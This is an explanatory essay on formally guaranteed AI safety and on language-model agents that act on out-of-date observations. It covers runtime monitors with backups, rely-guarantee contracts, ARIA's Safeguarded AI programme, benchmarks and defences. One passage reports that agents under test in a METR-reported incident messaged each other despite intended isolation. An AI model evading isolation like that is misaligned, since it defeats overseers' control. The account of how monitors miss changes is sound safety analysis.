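With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is only 37%. To reach 99% over the same number of steps, ε has to be about one in a hundred thousand. The formula also requires ε to hold at each step, given that the model has been right so far. An attacker who looks for the steps where the model is wrong will break that condition. It is also impossible to measure the frequency of an event that nobody has thought of.

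### A monitor needs something to fall back on

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is inaccurate and disables the AI if it finds any. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so they add a backup system that brings the car to a safe state. This works only if a safe state is still within reach when the monitor notices the mismatch:

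time to notice + time to switch + time to recover < time until harm

Whether the inequality holds depends on what other people may do in the meantime, so the backup needs a certificate too. If the backup relied on the same world model as the main system, both would fail together. Dalrymple and colleagues give the backup a smaller specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. For example, the robot's main certificate might assume that the colleague closes the door in at most 5 crossings out of 1,000. The backup stops the robot and reverses it, and its certificate might assume only that the door takes at least two seconds to close.

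The black-box simplex architecture runs this check in advance. A program looks ahead at the main controller's next steps and hands control to the backup if those steps would lead to a state from which the backup could no longer recover. As with Pek and Althoff's escape manoeuvres, the main controller can be a program that nobody understands. But the look-ahead uses a model of what other people can do, and an outside event that the model doesn't cover can still make recovery impossible between two checks. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, a 2022 survey, adds that information about the system itself may be partial or wrong, in which case the monitor may not detect the mismatch.

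Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest certificates that expire, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. A short certificate is easier to prove. It also looks much safer: with ε = 0.001, 100 steps give 90%, compared with 37% for 1,000 steps. But ten 100-step certificates in a row still give 37% unless somebody updates the model at each renewal.

Sometimes there is no fallback. An agent that deletes a file and then finds that the only other copy is gone can only report the loss. A storage service that keeps deleted files for 30 days creates a fallback, as long as the monitor checks within those 30 days and nobody empties the bin first.

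### Two certificates and no copy left

A company keeps two backup copies, A and B, of the same records. Agent 1 tidies the disk that holds A, and Agent 2 tidies the disk that holds B. Each comes with a certificate that it never deletes its copy unless the other copy exists. Each agent checks for the other copy and, if it finds it, deletes its own.

| Step | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | exists | exists |
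| Agent 1 checks for B | exists | exists |
| Agent 2 checks for A | exists | exists |
| Agent 1 deletes A | gone | exists |
| Agent 2 deletes B | gone | gone |

The two checks and two deletions can happen in six orders. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other begins, so the later agent finds a copy missing and keeps its own. In the other four, both agents check before either deletes, and the company loses its records. Tests would probably not reveal this fault. If each agent starts at a random moment in the same hour and waits one second between its check and its deletion, the records disappear in about one run out of 1,800. A hundred test runs would have a 5% chance of showing the fault.

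Whether either agent broke its certificate depends on what "unless the other copy exists" means. If it refers to the moment of deletion, Agent 2 broke its certificate, although its program did exactly what the verifier had approved. If the two agents delete at the same instant, neither breaks its certificate even on this strict reading, because both copies still exist when they start. If the phrase means only that the agent has checked for the other copy, both certificates hold whatever order the agents act in. The two certificates together don't guarantee that at least one copy survives, which is what the company wanted.

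Each proof used a world model in which only one agent deletes anything. If a verifier adds the other agent in the most cautious way, as something that may delete its own copy at any time, it won't approve deletion by either agent. That prevents this accident but also stops the agents from doing their job. To certify something useful, the verifier needs reliable information about what the other agent won't do.

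### What each program must promise the others

Programs that share a computer's memory have the same problem, and Susan Owicki and David Gries published a method for it in 1976. Each program gets its own proof, with conditions written between its steps that state what must be true at that point. The proofs are *interference-free* if no step of one program can make a condition in the other's proof false. For every condition p in one proof and every step a of the other program, the test is:

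if p and the precondition of a both hold, p still holds after a

Agent 1's proof needs "B exists" to hold between the agent's check and its deletion step. Agent 2's step "delete B" has the precondition "A exists". Both conditions can hold at once, and the step makes "B exists" false, so the test fails. The test doesn't require working through the possible orders of the steps. For two programs, each with ten steps and ten conditions, there are 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 tests, while the steps can interleave in 184,756 ways.

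But the tests require both programs and both proofs. The company may not have them if the agents come from rival suppliers, and it can't have them for an agent that it will install next year. In the early 1980s, Cliff Jones removed this requirement with *rely-guarantee* reasoning. Each program comes with two statements about change. Its *rely* condition R describes the changes by others that it can tolerate, and its *guarantee* G limits the changes that it makes itself. Its proof has to work under any interference that R permits. Two programs can then run together if each one's guarantee is at least as strict as the other's rely condition:

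G₁ → R₂ and G₂ → R₁

Agent 1 relies on nobody deleting B between its check and its deletion. Agent 2 guarantees only that it checks for A before it deletes B, which permits a deletion at exactly the wrong time. The implication fails, and the company can see this from the two statements without reading any code. It has several ways to repair them:

- Agent 2 guarantees never to delete B, so only Agent 1 may free space.
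- Both agents take a lock before checking and release it after deleting. Only one can hold the lock, so each can rely on the other not to delete in the meantime.
- The storage system carries out the check and the deletion as one indivisible step, and refuses to delete the last copy.

The indivisible step seems best. It never removes the last copy, so at least one copy survives any sequence of these steps. It also applies to everyone who deletes through the storage system, including people and agents without certificates. The other two repairs fail if an employee who has promised nothing types a delete command. A rely condition is an assumption about the environment, and the method also requires that somebody's guarantee support it.

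Dalrymple and colleagues discuss contracts between the components of one AI system, but each of their sketches has only one AI system to certify. One certificate they consider achievable is for a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If a customer can order half of a pathogen's sequence from one such machine and half from another, then join the halves, the pathogen can be made without either machine violating its certificate. To prevent this, the suppliers would have to compare orders, or each would have to refuse the halves as well.

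### Can anyone model an open environment?

Rely-guarantee reasoning needs a list of everyone who can interfere. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 paper by Seshia and colleagues, explains why such a list may be impossible to write, and Seshia and Wing both later co-authored the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. Formal verification had succeeded with systems such as device drivers, which have a well-defined boundary with their surroundings. A car in rush-hour traffic has no such boundary, and engineers may not even be able to say which variables matter. Another version of the paper mentions uncertainty about how many agents are present and which ones they are. An engineer can allow for almost anything, but the verifier will then report so many accidents that could never happen that its reports are useless.

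Dickson (2024) uses evidence from past engineering in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Companies have spent heavily on driverless cars, lives depend on them, and a proof that a car won't crash would be worth a great deal of money, yet nobody has produced one for any car. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory proved that the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis in which software faults account for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

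Human behaviour makes the modelling even harder. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't misinform anyone, its developer would have to know whether the reader will post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI all involve surroundings like these, and expects that guarantees will at best cover rough approximations of them over short periods.

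Defenders of guaranteed safe AI answer that a model can be vague and still be correct. A proof may require only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, not a prediction of its exact value. Dickson assumes that predicting a virus's effects requires simulating a human body for years. The defenders propose comparing every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anybody. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

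The virus example is the defenders' best, and it shows the main point of disagreement. If the biology is right, the check proves that a virus can't get into a cell by itself. Dickson points out that a sequence could also do harm if somebody inserted it into human DNA with CRISPR, a gene-editing technique. A model of proteins doesn't include that person, so it may be possible to prove that a virus can't infect a cell unaided but not that it can't cause harm.

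Defenders of guaranteed safe AI don't expect certificates for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. They look instead to electricity grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and individual choices tend to average out. This is a large concession, because in a shared office or on a shared computer, one person acting at the wrong moment can be enough to break a guarantee. But Dickson's argument is weaker where designers control what others can do. Open environments may be impossible to model well, but engineers can sometimes close off the part a proof depends on. For a storage system that refuses to delete the last copy of a file, designers need a complete list of the ways to delete a file, but no model of the users' minds.

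Better prediction won't remove the need for that work. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that machine-learning researchers use "world model" for a system that learns to predict its surroundings. Such systems typically leave out the operating assumptions and limits on which a safety claim depends. One may learn that collisions are more frequent in fog, but a safety engineer needs to know how thickening fog would affect a particular car's safety.

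### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding tools to put these ideas into practice. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple launched it and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann directs it. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann (2026) reports in the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on this has become less likely.

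The programme has changed accordingly. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train AI systems for the purpose, but moved the money to general tools because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). It also cancelled a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA is backing eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. As of October 2026, the programme is accepting proposals until 31 October, and ARIA plans to notify applicants on 30 November. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

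Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Designers decide which programs may change which data, so they can realistically aim to list every cause of change. Ammann cites seL4, a formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticises the wider ambitions in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but he broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work.

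The modelling languages are less advanced. Ammann wants a common foundation on which people can combine specialised languages, and which handles both ordinary probabilities and *Knightian uncertainty*, where nobody can name a probability. It could then express all three ways of representing the colleague. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work by Nicola Gambino in Manchester on a unified semantics and by Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard in Kent on probabilistic programs. In May 2026, the programme was still aiming to deliver a reference definition of the languages.

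Ammann also lists moving from single programs to true concurrency as a goal, which a verifier would need in order to handle two agents that delete at the same instant. Her reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining proofs of stability through assume-guarantee reasoning, which is closely related to Jones's method. She accepts one of Dickson's objections as an open problem, that whoever receives a certificate needs good reason to believe it belongs to the system in front of them. She wants the languages to express, among other specifications, a limit on the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Some side-effect penalties use the same inaction baseline.

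## Language-model agents acting on out-of-date observations

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a large language model decides what to do next. The model reads a request and a description of the current situation, reasons about them in text, and issues an action. The action may be a command, a mouse click or a *tool call*, which asks another program to, for example, read a calendar or send a payment. The agent then reads the result and repeats the cycle. Such agents do the kind of work Weld and Etzioni planned for their softbot, but usually without a classical planner whose assumptions are written down. Researchers still make the sole-cause assumption in how they define and train these agents.

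### A world that waits

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey, describe the agent's environment with a transition function:

T : S × A → P(S)

The survey's transition function has the same form as in a Markov decision process, with no input for what anybody else does. In the survey's example, an agent sends a command to turn off the lights. The lights go off with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 a slow network or a system error leaves them on. Nobody in the example switches the lights back on, though a modeller could include that possibility in the probabilities. But in the survey's model the agent reasons, then acts, and only then does the environment move to its next state. Reasoning takes no time, so the environment cannot change while the agent reasons.

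Training usually follows the same order. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard loop, in which the environment waits for the model to finish, however long that takes, and then computes the next state from the model's action. Even a test with other people in it can work this way. According to *ARE* (2025), VendingBench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, advances the clock only when the agent acts and delivers the customers' purchases in one batch every simulated morning, so the customers change the state but never while the agent is thinking.

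The assumption that only the agent acts is accurate for many tasks. A coding agent that works alone on its own copy of a project can think for an hour and find every file as it left it. The assumption is false when the same agent works in a folder that colleagues also use, and nothing in its training has prepared it for files that other people change.

### What can change in six and a half seconds

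Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600:

| Time | Web page | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | the price is $500 | takes a screenshot |
| 0 to 6.5 s | | reasons that $500 is within the limit |
| 4 s | the price rises to $700 | is still working from the screenshot |
| 6.5 s | the price is $700 | clicks "buy" |

The agent has reasoned correctly from the screenshot but spent $100 more than the user allowed. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. It is an old problem in file systems, and the softbot that deletes whatever is now called paper.tex has it too.

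Language models make the gap much longer. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between screenshot and click for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds across ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary work on a desktop computer. The sample is small and comes from one virtual machine, but the figures are similar to the 4 to 15 seconds that Xu cites for agents on Android phones.

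If once every ten minutes, on average, somebody changes something the agent relies on, the formula for undisturbed plans puts the probability of a change within 6.5 seconds at 1 − e^(−6.5/600), or about 1.1%. Over a task of 50 such steps, it is about 42%. These figures count only the time between each observation and the next action. An agent may also rely on an email or a price that it read twenty steps ago and hasn't checked since. At the same rate, the probability that it has changed in those 130 seconds is about 20%.

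### Most office tasks depend on nothing changing

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked how many everyday tasks have this weakness, which they define as a gap between two of the agent's actions during which the agent "assumes the environment remains unchanged" although somebody else may change it. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which cover banking, travel booking, office work and the messaging program Slack, and removed tasks about a different kind of attack and tasks with only one tool call. For each of the remaining 66 tasks, they went through the correct sequence of tool calls by hand, looking for a call that reads something and a later one that relies on it. They found such a pair in 56 of the 66.

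This means that the correct solution to 85% of these office tasks contains an unwritten assumption about the environment. Agents don't necessarily fail at that many tasks, because in most runs nobody changes anything at the wrong moment.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences with an agent based on GPT-4o:

- *Rewriting the request.* A program rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of plans with the weakness fell only from 55 to 53. Most requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools.
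- *Monitoring the sequence of calls.* GPT-4o goes through every ordered pair of tools in advance and labels the risky ones. A monitor then halts the agent before it completes a risky pair. It caught 25% of the weak sequences among the correct solutions and only 14% among those the agent planned itself, because descriptions of tools don't reveal what the user wants done with them.
- *Fusing tools.* A risky pair becomes a single tool that makes both calls in a row, without returning to the language model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

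With all three in place, the share of runs containing the weakness fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with 55 weak plans out of 66, unless it counts only what the monitor detected. Out of 66 tasks, the drop is also only from about eight to five, too small to support much of a conclusion. Fusing tools is the most convincing of the three, but it works only if an ordinary program can decide what to do with the result of the first call, and the fused tool still leaves 0.07 seconds in which another program can act.

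Few researchers have worked on the problem so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists two papers on it, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one on agents that use web browsers.

### Ten agents on pages that change

The browser study is by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*. Their definition is more exact. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent checks it and s_u its state when the agent acts, and let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent has gone wrong if:

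s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

A change elsewhere on the page is harmless because the action still refers to what the agent intended. The assumption that nothing on the page changes can therefore be weakened to cover only what the action refers to, just as "nobody else changes anything" was weakened to "nobody closes this door".

A web page can change before an agent acts on it without anyone intending the change. On the *Forbes* home page, an advertisement may load a few seconds after the article and cover the link the agent has decided to click. A person would see the advertisement appear and wait. Jiang and colleagues built nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule while the agent is reasoning, and added five real websites. In some cases the layout moves, in others a price or stock level changes, and in two a one-time password or a picture puzzle expires.

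Ten open-source agents attempted all 14 cases. Every agent failed every case in which a value changed or something expired. Seven also failed all five layout cases. The other three passed those five because they identify a button by its place in the page's code, while most of the rest click on a point on the screen. If the button has moved, these three agents still find it, and if it has gone, their action fails without hitting something else. Identifying the right object doesn't help when only its price has changed.

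None of the ten agents detected that its information was out of date. Adding a warning about page changes to the agent's instructions made no measurable difference, which makes sense because a model told to be careful still reasons about the old screenshot. The pages were designed to change at a bad moment, so these results don't measure how often agents buy overpriced tickets in practice.

A second check by an ordinary program did help. While the model reasons, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. Just before the action, the program reads this record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels it and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this check to one of the ten agents and ran each case ten times. The agent no longer failed any of the cases, and the check took less than 0.05 seconds.

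A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. With one relevant change every ten minutes, the risk that a change falls in one of these gaps is about 1.1% over a whole task of 50 steps, which was previously the risk for a single step. The check also causes false alarms, because many pages change all the time for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement. If a page does so every ten seconds on average and the model needs ten seconds to decide, only 37% of its actions will pass the check. The program also watches only the page in the agent's own browser, so it won't detect that somebody else has bought the last ticket if the shop's server doesn't update the page.

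### Rules that a program checks before each action

Many developers put a separate program between the language model and its tools, which compares each proposed action with a list of rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language for writing such rules. A rule has three parts:

- The *trigger* is an event, such as the agent being about to make a bank transfer.
- The *check* is a list of conditions, for example that the recipient isn't a family member.
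- The *enforcement* is what happens if all the conditions are true. The program can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider.

In tests, hand-written rules intercepted over 90% of the unsafe programs that a coding agent was about to run. A simulated household robot no longer carried out any dangerous instructions, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving program obeyed the traffic laws in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them or got stuck. These results are good partly because the people who wrote the rules worked from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test sets. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they intercepted 87% of the risky code and worked in five of the eight driving scenarios.

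AgentSpec's formal model links states by the agent's own actions:

s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ s₂ … sᵢ

The agent works out each new state from the observation that its last action returned. Other people's actions can therefore affect what the agent observes, but no transition represents those actions. Each condition in a rule is a function of the user's request and this chain of states. The system evaluates the conditions when the trigger occurs, deals with any violation, and then lets the action go ahead. One can therefore prove at most that no rule was violated at the time of the check. If a condition reads only the stored state sᵢ, the result applies to the moment of the last observation, before the model spent several seconds choosing its action. A developer can avoid this delay by writing a condition that queries the disk or the bank during the check.

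Whether a check can go out of date before the command runs depends on the rule. A check of "Never run a command that deletes files" stays valid because it depends only on the command's text, which nobody else can change between the check and the execution. "Delete this copy only if the other copy exists" depends on the state of the world, so its condition can become false at any time, as it did for the two agents that between them deleted both backups. Each rule of this second kind needs its own environment assumption, and a reviewer can pick these rules out of a list in a few minutes.

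Asking the user for approval lengthens the gap between observation and action. Under AgentSpec's formal semantics, the system acts once the user approves, without evaluating the conditions again. If the user takes five minutes to answer and a relevant change occurs every ten minutes on average, the approval is out of date in 39% of cases. Human approval may well be the safest way to judge whether an action is a good idea, but it is a poor way to establish that a fact about the world is still true, so the program should check such facts after the user answers.

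AgentSpec can also react to changes that others cause, because any change in the observed state may trigger a rule. One of the driving rules adjusts the car's distances as soon as another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead. But the rule checks only the current state, whereas a shield also rules out states from which other people's next moves could cause a violation. With the RSS values used for the driverless car, a follower at 72 km/h needs a gap of 40 metres, so a rule triggered at 10 metres would act far too late at that speed.

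### Tests in which the world keeps moving

Researchers have begun to build tests in which the environment keeps changing while the agent works, independently of what the agent does. One is *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta that gives agents errands in a simulated set of consumer apps. Some of the errands have deadlines. In some scenarios an independent agent replaces an app, such as the email program or the shop, and the agent under test has to work with it. A verifier checks every action that changes something, which matters for safety because a test that checks only the final state can miss damage done along the way.

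Schneider and colleagues changed the training as well as the test. In their real-time loop, the environment advances at fixed intervals, applying the model's action if one is ready and a "null" action if not. The transition function still takes a state and an action, but it is now defined for the case where the agent does nothing, which γ in the classical model is not. The cars in a game can therefore keep driving while the agent thinks.

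They measure time in *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. With an interval of 50 tokens, the world changes after roughly every two lines of the model's reasoning. All their agents started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and played two simple video games. In *Frogger* the player crosses a busy road, and in *Snake* steers a growing snake. An agent trained in the usual way, in a world that pauses while the agent reasons, lost at least 97% of its reward when the interval was short.

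There are two ways to fail here. The model may still be reasoning when the car arrives, or it may finish and choose a move that suited the road as it was some time ago. Schneider and colleagues added three changes to the training, one after the other, and measured the reward in *Snake*:

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens | Familiar tasks, 100 tokens | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
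|---|---|---|---|---|
| World waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| World moves during training | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Model also receives new observations while it reasons | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Intervals also start long and become shorter | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Training in a changing environment made the largest difference. Giving the model new observations while it was reasoning helped most at intervals of 200 tokens, which left it time to use them. Starting training with long intervals then brought most of the same benefit to shorter intervals on familiar tasks.

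An agent that output only moves, with no reasoning, kept up at any speed but earned little reward overall, and did even worse on tasks it hadn't trained on. AgileThinker, by Wen and colleagues, runs two processes, and the second picks quick moves from the first one's unfinished reasoning. In this comparison, AgileThinker lost about 60% of its reward on familiar tasks as the interval fell from 400 to 50 tokens, while the fully trained agent lost 18%.

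The experiment shows that a high score in an environment that pauses until the agent acts can be almost useless for predicting performance in one that keeps changing. The scores are not evidence about safety in an office, however. Cars in *Frogger* follow rules that a model can learn, and the "new" task used the same game. A colleague who edits a file without warning is much harder to anticipate. A reward of 0.85 also doesn't put a limit on how often the agent crashes.

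Most benchmarks with several agents also seem to pause the world while a model chooses an action. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares eight other multi-agent benchmarks for models that process images and text. Seven pause the world and the other players during this time, and the eighth does so in part. In ROAR, a shooting game for up to four players, the game and each agent run separately. Each agent takes the latest observation, chooses an action and leaves it for the game to collect. If no action is ready, the game uses a default.

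The experiments covered GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models. When the players had to cooperate, every model did worse in real time than when the game waited for them to act. When they competed, the stronger models could lose enough performance in real time to narrow their lead over the weaker ones. Putting one model in charge of the whole team, or adding more elaborate reasoning, improved coordination but also took time, which could cancel the benefit. A more careful agent therefore isn't automatically a safer one, because an extra round of reflection before each action improves the decision but also means the agent acts on an older observation.

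Other work tries to let agents take in new information while they think. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) run several processes of the same model at once, and each can read the others' working memory as it grows. One process could watch a stream of system messages while another plans a repair. The Qwen models they tested could work this way without extra training on tasks involving video, games and system monitoring. The models could also set up such processes themselves, though not yet reliably.

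*Retriever* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robot stalls if it waits for a slow model and acts on old information if it doesn't. In the paper's example, the robot's controller runs 200 times a second, the program that selects movements runs twice a second, and the language model that plans runs only when needed. The Retriever system requires the developer to specify which past observation each part may use, and it can replay a run exactly from its records. This lets investigators find out after an accident how old the information was, though it doesn't make the information any fresher.

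### An old plan over a newer one

Ordinary software can fail in the same way. In October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services that involved no AI agent disrupted many websites and apps. It began with DynamoDB, a database service on which many of Amazon's other services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book, where its entries change constantly as Amazon adds and removes equipment.

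According to Amazon's official summary, one program draws up plans for these entries, and three independent copies of another program, the *enactor*, put them into effect. Before an enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. The failure then took four steps:

1. One enactor made this check, found that its plan was newer, and began to work through the list of addresses. It met unusually long delays.
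2. Meanwhile, the planning program produced many newer plans, and a second enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first enactor reached DynamoDB's address for the Northern Virginia region and put its old plan in place of the new one.
4. The second enactor ran a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. This removed the plan that was now in force, and the address had no entries left.

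For almost three hours, programs had trouble reaching DynamoDB in that region, and other services took longer to recover. The automation couldn't fix the damage because the missing plan blocked further updates, so people had to repair it by hand.

The first enactor's check was correct at the time. As a precaution, the enactors updated each address in a transaction, so that two of them working at once could not leave an address with a mixture of two plans. But they compared the plans' ages outside the transaction. If the update had been conditional on the plan being newer than the one then in force, the third step would have failed harmlessly. Amazon ran three enactors so that the system would survive the loss of one, and for each enactor the other two were outside causes of change.

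Operators can also try to make the sole-cause assumption true by keeping agents isolated, but the isolation can fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test in the Hugging Face incident that July had exchanged messages with one another, though they were meant to be isolated. An argument that assumes each agent acts alone needs evidence from the run itself that the isolation held, because the test's design shows only what the operators intended.

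### Making the assumption true for a moment

Programmers have several remedies for out-of-date checks. Each makes the sole-cause assumption true for a short time in a small part of the world, and each works only if the other parties respect it.

A *version check* needs a storage system that numbers every change. The agent reads a document and its version number, say 7. After reasoning, it sends the new text with the condition "only if the version is still 7". The storage system compares the numbers and writes the text in one indivisible step. If someone else has already saved version 8, the system rejects the write, and the agent has to read the document again. In STRIPS terms, the storage system now tests the precondition at the moment of the action, so the planner no longer has to assume that it still holds.

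Under this scheme no one has to wait, but a slow agent may never complete a write. Suppose colleagues change a busy document every ten seconds on average. An agent that needs 6.5 seconds between reading and writing succeeds with probability e^(−0.65), or 52%, and needs about two attempts. An agent that reasons for a minute succeeds with probability e^(−6) and needs about 400 attempts, which take almost seven hours.

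A version check also covers only the records it names. If two agents are about to delete different backups and each checks only the version of its own target, both will find it unchanged and both deletions will go through. To prevent this, each agent would also have to make its deletion depend on the version of the other backup. The check has to cover everything the decision relied on, which is often hard to identify when a language model made the decision.

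A *lock* prevents the conflict by making others wait. While the agent holds the lock on a folder, it can reason as if nobody else could change the folder. But 50 steps of 6.5 seconds take more than five minutes, and colleagues won't keep accepting such waits. Systems therefore often let locks expire. If a lock lasts 60 seconds and the model needs 61, somebody else may already hold the lock when the agent writes. The storage system can catch this by giving each lock a higher number than the last and refusing any write that arrives with an old number. Most file locks on UNIX computers are also voluntary, so a program that doesn't ask for the lock can change the file anyway.

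In a *transaction*, a database carries out a group of reads and writes so that either all of them take effect or none do. With the strictest setting, the result is the same as if each transaction had run alone, so the agent can rely on the sole-cause assumption for the data in its transaction. This protection covers only the database, which can undo an entry in a table but not an email that the agent has sent or a payment that another company has received. It also does not cover a check made before the transaction starts, as the Amazon outage showed.

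Where none of these is available, the agent can at least look again before an irreversible step. This check has to be quick, because if the language model studies a new screenshot, another six seconds pass and the agent is no better off. A plain program should compare the few facts that matter, such as the price and the recipient's name, and cancel the action if any has changed. Jiang and colleagues also consider having a model judge the outcome after each action. This can catch a mistaken click that the agent can still undo, but it comes too late for a payment.

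To close the remaining gap of a tenth of a second, they propose two additions to web browsers. A browser could briefly lock part of a page while the agent acts on it. Or it could accept an action together with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds, which is a kind of version check. Both would guard against changes to the page on the user's computer, but not to the price on the shop's server. For the ticket, it would be better to send the $600 limit with the order, so that the shop checks the price at the moment of sale. Stock exchanges have long accepted such limit orders. If the shop accepted them too and honoured the limit, the agent could take as long as it needed to reason.
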